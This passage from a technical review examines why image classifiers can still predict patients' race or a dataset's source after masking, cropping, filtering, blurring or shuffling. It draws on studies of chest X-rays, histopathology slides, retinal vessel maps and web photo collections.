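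The results still suggest some candidates. A network could perhaps recognise a typical combination of illness and treatment, even if no single disease label predicts race well. Social circumstances could also affect an X-ray indirectly. Jabbour and colleagues trained networks on MIMIC-CXR to predict patients' type of insurance and marital status, with AUCs of 0.70 and 0.65. They suspect age explains much of this, because older Americans are more likely to be married or to have Medicare, the public insurance mainly for people over 65. When predicting insurance, the network focused on joints and the edges of bones, where age may show.

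### Race in tissue slides

*Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (Chen, Verma and colleagues, November 2026) is a much larger study of tissue slides. It covers 1,302,440 slides of 25 organs from 257,322 patients of the Mount Sinai Health System in New York. A foundation model converted small tiles of each slide into embeddings. For each organ, the team trained networks that weighted and combined a case's tiles to predict the patient's sex, age group or self-reported race.

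The average AUC across organs was 0.828 for sex, 0.733 for age group and 0.662 for race. The AUC for race ranged from 0.526 in the pancreas to 0.793 in skin, with stomach tissue at 0.776 and the colon and rectum at 0.759. The race AUCs are lower than those for X-rays, but these networks had to distinguish five categories, including a mixed group called "Other" that they could barely recognise. The average across categories gives each one equal weight.

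The slides probably contained less trace of the hospital than those Howard and colleagues studied, because Mount Sinai stains and scans its routine slides centrally. A single processing difference affecting all slides also doesn't explain the variation between organs well, since the networks should be able to detect it in the pancreas too. But the pancreas also had the lowest AUC for sex and age, so the networks may just have learned less from those slides.

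Differences in disease explain only part of the signal. When Chen and colleagues evaluated the networks within groups of similar diagnoses, the average AUC for race fell by only 0.012. They also trained new networks on small groups of cases, with racial categories balanced and diagnoses similar within each group. The average AUC fell from 0.662 to 0.594, but it was also low, at 0.607, when the groups mixed diagnoses, so most of the drop came from other changes to the training. In skin, the AUC was still 0.728.

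The study did not identify the tissue features responsible. For skin, the team used a language model to search the literature for possible explanations and check the sources it found. One candidate is pigment in the epidermis, the outermost layer. The team's earlier work on skin slides had also suggested that part of the signal comes from the epidermis. Alternatively, doctors may take biopsies from different parts of the body or for different reasons in patients of different races. Biopsy rates for psoriasis, at least, differ by race and ethnicity.

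If pigment is the main cue in skin, it is less spread out than the signal in chest X-rays, because it lies in the epidermis, which a pathologist can identify and cut out of the image. Pigment would not explain the results for the stomach or colon, which have no epidermis.

### How much of the X-ray signal is explained?

The view alone can explain very little of the original AUCs of about 0.97 and above. If a share p of one group's films and a smaller share q of another's come from the bedside, ranking films only by view gives

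AUC = 0.5 + (p − q)/2.

With shares of 70% and 50%, this is 0.60. To reach 0.97, the shares would have to differ by 94 percentage points.

Other technical differences could add to this, but Burns and colleagues provide strong evidence that the main technical settings are not the whole explanation. Besides their models of grey levels, they trained convolutional networks on whole images from a single machine model at Emory. The AUC for separating Black from White patients was 0.99, and it stayed at 0.99 when they used only films with the same tube voltage and a narrow range of exposure. The machine, a Carestream DRX-Revolution, is a mobile unit, so nearly all of these films were probably taken at the bedside. Positioning, framing or later processing could still have differed between the groups.

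Grey levels don't account for an AUC of 0.99 either. With an AUC of about 0.67 on this machine, they would be a weak cue, and it would take about 28 independent cues of that strength to reach 0.99 in the averaging model. Gichoya's team also tested networks on CheXphoto, which contains re-digitised versions of CheXpert films. Re-digitising changes brightness and contrast and adds traces of its own. The networks did worse than on the original films but still better than chance, which suggests that the signal depends only partly on the exact grey values.

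Most of the signal therefore remains unexplained. Technical differences explain part of it, but they seem to matter more for unequal error rates in diagnosis than for race prediction. The rest probably comes largely from many small differences in patients' bodies, whatever their causes, because equipment can't easily explain a signal that persists across hospitals and among films from a single machine. This is an inference by elimination, and unrecorded differences in how patients were positioned could weaken it. A generator like the one Lang and colleagues built might allow a more direct test. Researchers could edit the bones, lungs and collarbones in a large set of films until these features no longer differed between groups, then train a new network on the edited films and measure how far the AUC falls.

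## Why can masking and cropping leave the signal in place?

Masking or cropping removes a cue only if the cue lies entirely in the deleted pixels. A metal token in a corner can be removed this way, but a signal spread over a whole X-ray may survive in the remaining pixels. The outline of the mask may itself be informative, and the software that draws the mask may work differently for different groups of patients. A network trained on masked images may also learn a weaker cue that a network trained on intact images hardly used.

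*Mask of truth* lists several studies that hid the relevant part of medical images to see whether classifiers need it. In 2019, Bissoto and colleagues tested melanoma classification on skin photographs with the lesion removed. In 2021, Hemelings and colleagues got good results detecting glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, after removing the optic disc from the images. The disc is where the nerve leaves the eye and where doctors look for damage. Haynes and colleagues later found that COVID-19 classifiers could still tell healthy from unhealthy chest X-rays with the lungs removed. Aslani and colleagues used cropping as a remedy, cutting X-rays down to the area around the lungs to remove text at the borders.

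### What the remaining pixels contain

In the averaging model with ε/σ = 0.01, a crop that keeps a third of the pixels lowers the AUC only from 0.999 to 0.97. Pushing it below 0.6 requires deleting more than 99% of the image. Real signals are less evenly spread, but Gichoya's team found that blacking out any one of nine patches barely affected the prediction of race.

*Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (Dack and Dai, 2025) tested how much information about an X-ray's source survives cropping. The researchers took 100,000 frontal films from each of four public collections, converted them to the same size and file format, and trained networks to identify which collection each film came from. They cropped each film to a box around the lungs and put black patches over the top corners, where markers usually appear. A ResNet50 network still reached an F1 score, which accounts for both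 missed cases and false alarms, of 99.3%, compared with about 25% for guessing. When they kept only the heart, the lungs and the adjoining large vessels, the score was 99.0%.

Some of this signal may come from how the files were compressed. Two of the collections had to be converted to JPEG, while the other two were already JPEGs, so their compression histories probably differed, which would leave a trace in any crop.

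In *Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms*, Erukude (2024) cut a much smaller crop, 20 by 20 pixels, from the top left corner of every image in six datasets. He trained new networks to recognise the image's class from these crops, which mostly showed nothing. In a separate test, he kept the whole image but shuffled its pixels at random, which destroys every shape.

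| Dataset | Full image | Corner only | Pixels shuffled | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette (photographs) | 59% | 17% | 10% | 10% |
| Natural images (photographs) | 85% | 27.6% | 40.5% | 14.3% |
| CT scans of lungs | 70% | 44% | 38% | 25% |
| COIL-20 (objects on a turntable) | 100% | 27.8% | 20% | 5% |
| Yale Faces | 70% | 17.7% | 18.8% | 6.7% |
| Caltech 20 (mixed pictures) | 36.6% | 12.7% | 11.6% | 5% |

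Accuracy on the corners was above chance in every dataset. For comparison, a corner of this size has an AUC of 0.61 in the averaging model. A patch of blue sky is reasonable evidence for an aeroplane, so the result doesn't always indicate a shortcut. It is more suspicious in COIL-20, where a fixed camera photographed every object in the same set-up. Some of the test sets were also small. In Yale Faces, 17.7% means the network got 16 of 90 images right, when guessing would have got 6.

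Shuffling in larger tiles gave less consistent results. In COIL-20, accuracy fell from 20% with single pixels to 13% with 16 by 16 tiles and 10% with 32 by 32 tiles, although it should rise with tile size because larger tiles preserve more of an object. The networks probably hadn't learned all they could from the shuffled images.

Erukude also trained networks on transformed corners. A Fourier transform, which replaces the picture with a map of its wave patterns, reduced accuracy to chance on Imagenette but only from 27.8% to 26% on COIL-20. He had first converted the images to greyscale, so the loss of colour may explain the drop on Imagenette. A wavelet transform, which records the frequency and position of details, raised accuracy from 44% to 56% on the CT scans and from 27.8% to 31.4% on COIL-20, but lowered it on the two sets of photographs. He concludes that wavelets can distinguish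 hidden background noise from meaningful context. The evidence is weak, because the gain on COIL-20 amounts to five test images and accuracy on the corners of Yale Faces fell slightly.

Removing obvious differences around the edge of an image doesn't necessarily eliminate the signal either. *Does the Quantum Layer Help?*, a benchmark of brain tumour classifiers, removed the background and borders from MRI scans and standardised their size and intensity. Thumbnails of 8 by 8 pixels were still enough to sort the scans into four classes with 69.7% accuracy, because they preserved the coarse anatomy and the plane of the scan. Covering the tumour lowered one classifier's accuracy only from 85.6% to 83.0%.

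### What the outline reveals

Dack and Dai also discarded the grey values. They used software to outline 14 structures in each film and trained networks on only these outlines, drawn one pixel wide. ResNet50 still identified each film's collection with an F1 score of 88.6%, or 86.6% with filled shapes. This may be because the patients or their positions differ between collections, or because the software traces the same anatomy differently on each collection's films. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, but it shows that blacking out everything except the lungs leaves a good deal of information in their shape.

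Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, describe the problem mathematically. Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the masked image. The mutual information I(x′; C) measures how much x′ reduces one's uncertainty about C, and they split it into three terms:

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

The term I(C; x′ | M) is the information about C that the masked image adds when the mask is already known, and I(C; M) is the information the mask provides by itself. The subtracted term is the information the mask would still add when the masked image is already known. If the hidden pixels are a uniform colour that appears nowhere else, anyone can work out the mask from the masked image, so the subtracted term is zero and all of the mask's information about C counts towards the result.

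Suppose the task is to decide whether an object is on the left or right side of a picture. Covering the object exactly with a black mask makes the task no harder, because the mask is on the same side as the object was.

Rong and colleagues measured the effect on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They used saliency methods to choose which pixels to hide, then trained a network on the masks alone. The network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for one trained on the full photographs. This is close to a worst case because a classifier that had seen the whole photograph determined which pixels to hide, as in the experiment by Carter and colleagues. By contrast, the outline of a lung is informative only to the extent that the lung's shape differs between classes.

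The effect also occurs without retraining. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, covered objects in photographs with black or grey patches of the same shape and tested a network trained on intact images. For sunglasses and obelisks, whose outlines were still recognizable in the patches, accuracy fell much less than it did with a method that makes the network skip the covered area.

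### When the mask-drawing software differs between groups

Photographs of the retina show pigment, which tends to be darker in Black babies than in White babies. Researchers who build software to detect retinopathy of prematurity, an eye disease of premature babies, therefore often reduce the photographs to maps of the blood vessels, assuming that this removes the pigment. *Not Color Blind* (Coyner, Singh and colleagues, 2021) tested this assumption on 4,095 photographs of 245 babies with normal retinal vessels. Parents identified 94 of the babies as Black and 151 as White.

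The maps came from a U-Net, a network that labels every pixel of an image. Each pixel's brightness, from 0 to 255, represents the U-Net's estimated probability that the pixel belongs to a main vessel. The team then removed more information from the maps. Thresholding turns pixels below a chosen brightness black. Binarising turns every remaining pixel white, which removes differences in brightness. Skeletonising thins each vessel to a line one pixel wide, which removes differences in width.

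The team trained a new network to predict race from each version. For colour photographs, the AUC was 0.999 per image. The table shows the results for the vessel maps.

| Pixel values kept | Vessel map | Binarised | Skeletonised |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.959 | 0.974 | 0.944 |
| 100 or more | 0.869 | 0.869 | 0.837 |
| 200 or more | 0.790 | 0.775 | 0.795 |
| 250 or more | 0.528 | 0.515 | 0.522 |
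| 10 or less | 0.905 | 0.970 | 0.949 |

The AUC approached chance only when the maps were almost completely black. Combining all of a baby's images raised the AUC to 0.995 for the full vessel maps and 0.990 for their skeletons, though the test set contained only 70 babies. (The paper's headline figure for the vessel maps, 0.938, is the area under a different curve, for which chance is about 0.39.) A second researcher repeated the main experiment with a new split of the babies and got an AUC of 0.97 per image for the vessel maps.

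Coyner and colleagues offer two explanations. Black and White babies' vessels may really differ in some way that people can't see, or the U-Net may draw them differently depending on how dark the retina is. They favour the second explanation, partly because 93% of the babies in the U-Net's training data were White.

The last row of the table supports this. Those maps contain only pixels that the U-Net gave a probability of at most 4%, and they look black to the human eye. Once binarised, they predicted race about as well as the full maps. Most of these pixels are probably not main vessels, and may be deeper vessels that show through a lighter retina. The number of non-black pixels in the full maps also differed clearly between the two groups.

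But the U-Net was trained on greyscale images with adjusted contrast, and the team acknowledges that it can't fully explain the results. The maps restricted to values of 200 or more contain only vessels that the U-Net detected with fairly high confidence, and they still had an AUC of about 0.79. Vessel width can't be the whole reason, because the skeletons performed just as well. The vessels might branch differently, or the U-Net might miss more of them in darker eyes. One way to test this would be to artificially lighten or darken the same photographs and see how much the U-Net's maps change.

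Studies of other organs have also found that such software can be less accurate for some groups. According to *Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation* (2025), researchers first reported this in 2021 for heart MRI, where the software was more accurate for White people, who made up most of the training data. Later studies found biases in brain MRI, skin images and bone X-rays. *Investigating Demographic Bias in Brain MRI Segmentation* (2025) found that two tools outlined a small brain structure more accurately when the people in the training and test data were of the same race, but it found no such effect in a third tool, nnU-Net. These studies measured accuracy, not whether race could be predicted from the outlines, but a network could learn a systematic error in the outlines.

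### Training a new network on what is left

Suppose the visible signs of a disease give an AUC of 0.90 and an unrelated trace elsewhere in the film gives 0.75. If the two are independent, the squares of their d′ values add in the averaging model, and together they give an AUC of 0.93. The trace therefore adds little for a network trained on full films. If researchers hide the signs of disease and train a new network, it can use only the trace and can reach 0.75. That result would exaggerate how much the original network depended on the trace.

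The main experiment in *Mask of truth* used both retrained and test-time removal. The researchers took 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection, and trained networks to recognise five conditions, including pneumonia, an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs. Two of the five versions of each X-ray had no lungs, and two had only the lungs. In each pair, one version followed the exact outline of the lungs, and the other used a rectangular box around them, which hides their shape and also includes the heart.

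With the whole box blacked out, new networks still had an AUC of at least 0.74 for every condition. For each condition, they did better than age, sex and the X-ray view together, which gave AUCs of 0.60 to 0.77. Networks trained on full images also did better on films without lungs than on films with only the lungs, where some scores were close to chance. This comparison has the same problem as the lung test by Gichoya's team, since a film without lungs looks more like an ordinary X-ray. The lung-only scores improved considerably when the researchers also showed the area just around the lungs, so the networks may have needed anatomy at the lungs' edges and not just a shortcut.

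A radiology resident with five years of experience also read 75 of the films. The resident found only two of the 35 cases of the five conditions in films with the lungs or the whole box hidden. One was an enlarged heart, which is still visible when only the lungs are hidden. Because the resident found so few cases, it's unlikely that the networks relied mainly on ordinary signs of disease outside the lungs. But only one person read the films, and the resident didn't know each film's view and found even some full images difficult.

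On full X-rays from an American collection, the networks trained without the box had AUCs of only 0.52 to 0.58. These low scores would fit a cue specific to PadChest. However, the networks' training images had not shown the lungs, and networks trained on only the lungs also did poorly on the American X-rays.

The same researchers got a very different result for glaucoma, using 1,345 photographs of the retina. Doctors judge the disease in such photographs by the size of the cup, a hollow in the optic disc, relative to the whole disc. New networks had an AUC of 0.68 on full photographs, 0.78 on the disc alone, 0.58 with the disc removed and 0.44 with a box around the disc removed. One would hope for these results from a network that uses the right evidence.

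But the networks trained on the disc alone seem to have relied partly on its size, which by itself is not a sign of glaucoma. When the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area in only the photographs with glaucoma, the AUC rose to 1.0. The enlargement also revealed a thin ring of retina, so size may not be the only reason for the rise. Hiding the lungs exposed a possible shortcut because the networks could still find a cue elsewhere in the film. Hiding the disc removed both its size and the real evidence of glaucoma, because both are found in the same part of the photograph.

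### A case where cropping helped

Masking and cropping can still reduce what a diagnostic network encodes. In Sutariya and Petersen's experiment, both made it harder for probes to predict race on CheXpert. The table shows the full results as AUCs averaged over five training runs.

| Training and test images | Race, MIMIC-CXR | Race, CheXpert | Diagnosis, MIMIC-CXR | Diagnosis, CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
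| Intact | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.764 | 0.742 |
| Masked | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.759 | 0.696 |
| Cropped | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.763 | 0.738 |

The drops in race prediction on CheXpert are larger than the variation between runs. Cropping may have lowered diagnostic performance so little because it doesn't create the sharp black edges that masking does. *MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification* (2025) also found that tight lung masks lowered diagnostic performance and that looser masks recovered part of the loss.

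However, the probes had learned to recognise race on MIMIC-CXR, so they may have missed information that the networks encoded differently on CheXpert. Training new probes on CheXpert would test this. Weaker encoding of race also didn't always mean more equal performance. Masking reduced the encoding most, but the average difference in diagnostic AUC between racial groups on CheXpert was 0.079 with masked films, compared with 0.078 with intact films and 0.068 with cropped films.

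### What a masking test can establish

If a new network can predict the label from masked images, the visible pixels and the mask together contain information about the label, but further tests are needed to find out where that information lies. *Deep Learning for Schatzker Classification on Anteroposterior Radiographs* (Na and Ahn, 2026) demonstrates this with knee X-rays of 128 patients with fractures at the top of the shinbone. There were six types of fracture to recognise, so guessing would give a balanced accuracy of 0.167. A new network scored 0.257 with the shinbone blacked out, compared with 0.297 for one trained on the whole film. This small difference does not show that the bone is uninformative, because a network trained on the shinbone alone scored 0.367. A simple model given only the outline of the mask scored 0.213, which the study could not reliably distinguish from the 0.257.

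As another check on the outline, Balasubramanian and Feizi cut the mask into four pieces and moved each to the opposite corner of the image, which hides the same amount but destroys the mask's informative shape. Rong and colleagues instead fill the gap with averages of neighbouring pixels plus a little noise, so that a network can't easily detect where the mask was. This would be a poor way to remove a distributed cue, because the filled pixels would have similar brightness to their surroundings.

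Gradually enlarging the mask can help too. *Assessing the Reliability of Micro-Doppler Spectrogram Classification from the DIAT-μSAT JPEG Archive* did this with radar images of six kinds of object, masked so that only traces near the border remained. Two classifiers had balanced accuracies of 67% and 70%. With the mask four pixels wider, both scored 33.3%, twice the chance level. Every image was now blank except those of a mechanical bird, which still had a few coloured pixels. The classifiers could recognise the bird and gave all the blank images the same label, so they got two of the six classes right. When the mask was widened by another four pixels, every image was blank and accuracy fell to chance. The paper does not treat the earlier scores as proof of a shortcut, because the border could also contain genuine radar signal.

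A score at chance doesn't rule out a shortcut either. A model may need the whole image to pick up a distributed signal, and the mask may completely cover a cue such as the size of the optic disc.

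## Why can filtering, blurring and shuffling leave the signal in place?

A mask deletes one region, so it does little against a cue that is also present elsewhere. Filtering changes the whole image, so it seems better suited to a cue spread across the image. It works well if the cue occupies only a few frequencies, but many cues are spread over the frequencies as well as the pixels, and a network can still detect them after a filter has deleted most of the frequencies.

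### How a Fourier filter works

A Fourier transform describes a 224 by 224 pixel image as a sum of waves, using 50,176 coefficients that give the waves' strengths and positions. This loses no information, since adding up the waves restores every pixel. Researchers usually arrange the coefficients in a square with the longest waves at the centre, so that a coefficient's distance from the centre is the number of times its wave repeats across the image.

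A filter deletes some coefficients and turns the rest back into an image. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) writes this as

X_filtered = F⁻¹(F(X) ⊙ M_r),

where X is the image, F is the Fourier transform, F⁻¹ reverses it, and M_r is a mask of ones and zeros. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying each coefficient by the mask's value at the same place. A low-pass mask has ones inside a circle of radius r and zeros outside, and a high-pass mask is the reverse.

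A cue can cover every pixel and still occupy very few frequencies. The uniform brightness shift in the averaging model changes only the coefficient for the image's mean, so any high-pass filter removes it completely. A single bright pixel in a corner is easy to crop out, but filtering doesn't remove it because it contributes equally to all frequencies. Some cues are spread across both pixels and frequencies. For example, a camera's sensor leaves a faint, irregular pattern on every photograph, and neither a crop nor a filter removes all of it.

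### A cut at radius 40

A circle of radius 40 contains about π × 40² ≈ 5,027 of the 50,176 coefficients, or 10%. Suppose a faint pattern has the same signal-to-noise ratio at every frequency, and the noise at different frequencies is independent. The squares of the d′ values then add up, so keeping a share p of the coefficients keeps a share p of d′², and

d′ after filtering = √p × d′ before filtering.

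A high-pass filter at radius 40 keeps 90% of the coefficients and therefore 95% of the separation. A low-pass filter keeps 10% of the coefficients and 32% of the separation. If d′ was 4.48 before filtering, as in the example with ε/σ = 0.01, the AUC is still 0.999 after high-pass filtering but falls to 0.84 after low-pass filtering.

In real photographs, the ratio is rarely the same at all frequencies. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) shows that natural images are concentrated in the low frequencies, while random pixel noise is spread evenly. A faint sensor pattern therefore stands out most at high frequencies, where the photograph has little contrast. If the photograph's power falls with the square of the frequency, as it roughly does in practice, the low-pass filter leaves only about 10% of the pattern's separation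 and the high-pass filter leaves more than 99%.

Low-pass filtering is thus the better defence against fine traces, and it may reduce accuracy on the intended task only slightly. Yin and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet photographs that had been low-pass filtered to keep a square of 45 by 45 coefficients, about 4% of the total. It recognised 70.8% of the filtered photographs correctly, compared with 76.2% for an ordinary network on intact ones. But it performed worse than the ordinary network under fog and changes in contrast, which mostly affect low frequencies. A low-pass filter could therefore make a network more dependent on differences in contrast between hospitals.

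### Blurred images and images that look blank

Blurring is a softer form of low-pass filtering. A Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, shrinks fast waves more than slow ones but reduces none of them to zero. At any frequency, it shrinks the cue and the rest of the image by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. If pixel values were stored with perfect precision, a network could reverse the blur.

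Rounding limits how much blurring a signal can survive. A blur with a standard deviation of one pixel reduces stripes that alternate from pixel to pixel to 0.7% of their original contrast. Stripes that differed by 20 grey levels then differ by about 0.14, and this difference mostly disappears if the file stores only whole grey levels. Stripes twice as wide keep 29% of their contrast and easily survive rounding.

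High-pass filtering can make an image look blank for a different reason. The filter removes the broad light and dark areas that make up most of the contrast, and what is left may vary by only a grey level or two. A person sees uniform grey, but a network can multiply these small differences by 50 if its first layer has large enough weights. Many networks also contain normalisation layers, which subtract an average and divide by the standard deviation. Rescaling enlarges the cue and the noise by the same factor, so d′ stays the same.

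When Yin and colleagues trained networks on severely high-pass-filtered photographs, the networks reached 50% accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 categories using details so hard to see that the team had to rescale the pictures to make them visible in print. With severe low-pass filtering, accuracy was above 30% even when the photographs looked like simple blobs of colour. Gichoya and colleagues' networks also predicted race from filtered X-rays that radiologists could no longer recognise as X-rays.

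These networks had trained on filtered images. Filtering only the test images can make information seem lost when it isn't. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* tested networks on CIFAR-10 images that had been passed through a low-pass filter with a radius of 5. A standard network was 18.6% accurate, while one trained with a penalty that encouraged it to use low frequencies reached 78.3% on the same images.

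### Naming the dataset

Dataset classification, in which a model has to tell which collection a photograph came from, tests these ideas on a large scale. Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros introduced it in 2011 as a game called "Name That Dataset". *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) repeated it with three large collections: YFCC, which contains photographs from the website Flickr, and CC and DataComp, which contain captioned images from across the web. A convolutional network trained on a million images from each collection identified the source of 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty machine-learning researchers averaged 45.4%, even though they could browse the training images for as long as they liked.

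Liu and He suspected that the network might be using compression or colour artefacts, so they altered the images in several ways and trained a new network each time. Accuracy was 80.2% after strong random colour changes, 78.1% after the stronger of two blurs and 75.1% after the stronger of two levels of random noise. It was 78.4% when they reduced the images to 64 by 64 pixels and 68.4% at 32 by 32. They concluded that low-level signatures were not the main explanation.

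The test is weaker than it looks because a spread-out cue can survive each of these alterations. The stronger noise had a standard deviation of 0.3, or about 77 grey levels if the scale runs from 0 to 1. In the averaging model with σ = 50, adding this noise raises the total to about 91 grey levels and lowers d′ from 4.48 to 2.45, which still gives an AUC of 0.96. Noise does more damage to very fine traces, which are normally easier to detect because photographs have little contrast at high frequencies. But blurring and noise leave many other cues intact. Liu and He also found that a network with only 7,000 parameters, too few to encode much about what photographs depict, reached 72.4%.

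In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) tested which kinds of information separate the same three collections. They again trained a new network for each alteration, but for less time, so accuracy on intact images was 82.0%.

| What the network received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Intact images | 82.0% |
| High frequencies only (beyond radius 40) | 79.2% |
| Low frequencies only (within radius 40) | 70.4% |
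| Patches of 16 by 16 pixels in shuffled order | close to 82% |
| Single pixels, shuffled the same way in every image | 58.5% |
| Single pixels, shuffled at random | 52.2% |
| The image's mean colour | 48.5% |
| Copies reconstructed by an autoencoder | 77.4% |
| Guessing | 33.3% |

The filter results fit a signal with a broad spectrum, since the high-pass filter keeps nine times as many coefficients as the low-pass filter and reduced accuracy much less. The team also converted the images to greyscale before filtering, so the loss of colour may explain part of both drops. In a separate comparison using a filter that fades out gradually, a ResNet-34 network scored 81.6% on high-pass images, the same as on intact ones. But object outlines also survive high-pass filtering, so these results don't identify the signal.

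When Zeng and colleagues raised the radius of the high-pass filter from 115 to 150, accuracy went up, even though the share of coefficients that remained fell from about 18% to about 0.6%. The remaining coefficients are all in the corners of the square, which represent the finest diagonal patterns an image can hold. These patterns reveal little about what a photograph shows, so the signal is more likely to come from processing traces than from the photograph's content. Deleting coefficients can't add information, but it can make the cue easier to learn. The team suggests that at radius 115, less informative frequencies obscure the more informative ones.

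### What shuffling preserves

Shuffling an image's pixels doesn't change how many there are of each colour, so it preserves the averaging model's brightness cue and grey-level counts like those Burns and colleagues used to predict race. Even the mean colour, which is only three numbers per image, helps to identify which collection an image came from, partly because YFCC's images are darker than the others.

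Shuffling every image in the same way removes no information, because anyone who knew the order could put the pixels back. Accuracy still fell from 82.0% to 58.5%, because convolutional filters detect patterns among neighbouring pixels and the shuffle had moved those pixels apart. Accuracy also depends on the network. With random shuffling, Zeng and colleagues got 60.8% with ResNet-34 and 52.2% with their usual network.

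Shuffling an image in patches of 16 by 16 pixels preserves nearly all of its local detail. Grain, sharpening and the 8-by-8 blocks of JPEG compression all fit inside a patch, as do small objects and parts of larger ones. Shuffling destroys the layout of the scene, but the network could evidently do the task without it.

An autoencoder compresses an image to a short code, here with a sixteenth as many numbers as the image, and then rebuilds it. Zeng and colleagues expected this to suppress compression artefacts and similar traces, and took the small drop to 77.4% as a sign that such traces matter less than content. However, an autoencoder is trained to reproduce its input, so a blurry image should still come out blurrier than a sharp one. Sharpness depends on how large the original image was.

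### Could image size explain the result?

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that networks tell these collections apart mainly by image resolution. The network always receives 224 by 224 pixels, but the originals vary in size. DataComp has many images around 100 pixels across, while images around 640 pixels across are more typical of CC. Small images are stretched and large ones shrunk, and resizing leaves traces. Stretching also can't add detail. An image 100 pixels wide can contain waves that repeat at most 50 times across its width, so after stretching it has almost nothing above that frequency.

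One test of whether networks use this cue used artificial textures without recognisable content. Three networks trained to name the dataset each received 1,000 textures of each size. They assigned 746 to 831 of the 100-pixel textures to DataComp, but only 226 to 260 of the 640-pixel ones, and they assigned 493 to 571 of the 640-pixel textures to CC. This is good evidence that size affects the networks' answers, but the cue may matter less for real photographs because textures contain few other cues.

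In a second experiment, every image was shrunk to 112 by 112 pixels before being enlarged to 224 by 224, and accuracy fell from 84–87% to 68–72%. Shrinking the images hides some differences in resolution, but it also deletes about three quarters of the coefficients, including real detail in the larger photographs. The drop therefore reflects the loss of both resolution differences and real detail.

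Saleknia and Sabokrou also trained networks only on "residual" images. They made these by resizing each original to 224 by 224 pixels and back again, then taking the difference between the result and the original. The networks reached 88–89%, better than on the ordinary images. This shows that resolution is highly informative, but it exaggerates how much of that information an ordinary network receives. The residual contains the fine detail that shrinking a large image removes and is nearly empty for a small image, so it reveals the original size much more clearly than the resized image does.

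Low-pass filtering tests their explanation. In Zeng and colleagues' procedure, an image originally 100 pixels wide keeps only waves that repeat up to about 44 times across it after resizing and cropping. A low-pass filter at radius 40 therefore removes most of the evidence that distinguishes it from a larger image. Some evidence remains because stretching also softens slightly coarser detail. Accuracy with this filter was still 70.4%. Reducing the images to 64 by 64 pixels leaves at most 32 repeats, and Liu and He's network still reached 78.4%. A network can therefore do well with little evidence of resolution, but the original networks may still have used it.

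The size of the effect may also depend on the training procedure. Saleknia and Sabokrou resized images directly to a square and used 10,000 training images per collection. Liu and He used 100 times as many and trained on random crops enlarged by varying amounts, which should make the images' original size harder to recognise.

### Captions, outlines and clusters

Zeng and colleagues' strongest evidence for differences in content comes from tests in which the classifier was not given the original pixels. A language model that accepts images described each one, and a text classifier predicted its source from the description. Accuracy was 63.8% with single-sentence captions and 66.1% with paragraph-long ones. It was 69.8% with maps that coloured each pixel by object type, and 61.9% with labelled boxes around objects. Judging from the captions, plausible reasons are that YFCC has more outdoor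 scenes and groups of people, while DataComp has more products on plain backgrounds.

Resolution could still affect these descriptions indirectly. A captioning model may miss details in a small, blurry image, and segmentation software may draw its outlines differently. Software for mapping retinal vessels may similarly work differently on darker retinas. Outlines without object names identified the source with 73.2% accuracy, better than the maps with names. This result could reflect real differences in shape or the effect of sharpness on the outlines.

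Captions carry less information than segmentation maps, so they are better evidence. In another test, Zeng and colleagues gave the short captions to an image generator and trained a network on the results. All the new images came from the same generator, so they carried no direct trace of the original file, yet the network still identified the source of 58.1% of them. Saleknia and Sabokrou's experiments don't address the captions or the segmentation maps. It therefore seems likely that content alone is enough for an accuracy of roughly 60–66%. It is unclear how much of the remaining accuracy comes from resolution, partly because different cues overlap. Giving a network both the shuffled pixels (52.2% alone) and the object boxes (61.5% in that comparison) raised accuracy to 68.9%, but adding the boxes to the outlines did not improve accuracy.

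Saleknia and Sabokrou estimate a much smaller difference in content. They converted the images into embeddings with DINOv2, a self-supervised encoder, reduced each embedding to 20 numbers, and grouped them into three clusters without using the source labels. The best matching of clusters to collections was correct for 46.95% of images. The same method reached 81.8% on CIFAR-10, whose categories are distinct kinds of object.

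Clustering does not reward a network for finding subtle artefacts, as a further test confirms. The researchers enlarged DataComp images with software that adds realistic detail, then tried to separate the enlarged images from the originals. A linear probe on DINOv2's embeddings was right 76.6% of the time, while clustering was right 50.0% of the time, no better than chance.

But clustering would overlook subtle differences in content for the same reason. It finds the largest groupings in the data, such as indoor and outdoor scenes, and two collections can differ slightly in hundreds of topics without forming separate groups. A classifier can add up these differences, as it does with faint differences between pixels. Using up to ten clusters didn't help much, but ten is few for collections this varied. The 46.95% is therefore better treated as a low estimate of the difference in content.

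### When the cue occupies only a few frequencies

Filtering is much more promising against a cue confined to a few frequencies. For instance, a grid that repeats every 8 pixels appears in a 224-pixel image only at 28 cycles per image and multiples of 28. If a cue lies entirely in 5% of the coefficients, deleting them removes it, but a cue spread evenly over the spectrum would keep √0.95, or about 97%, of its separation after the same deletion.

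Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) looked for such cues in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* They call them frequency shortcuts, meaning small sets of frequencies that a network relies on to recognise a particular class. They first trained networks on artificial images whose classes differed in particular frequency bands. The networks learned the class confined to a single band first, whether that band was the lowest or the highest, so networks don't always start with low frequencies when learning to classify.

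The team deleted one frequency at a time from photographs in ten ImageNet categories and measured how much worse a trained network did on each category. They then kept only the 5% of frequencies that mattered most, and the network still recognised 80% of zebras, presumably by their stripes, and 54% of container ships. It also confidently labelled a person in zebra-patterned clothes as a zebra.

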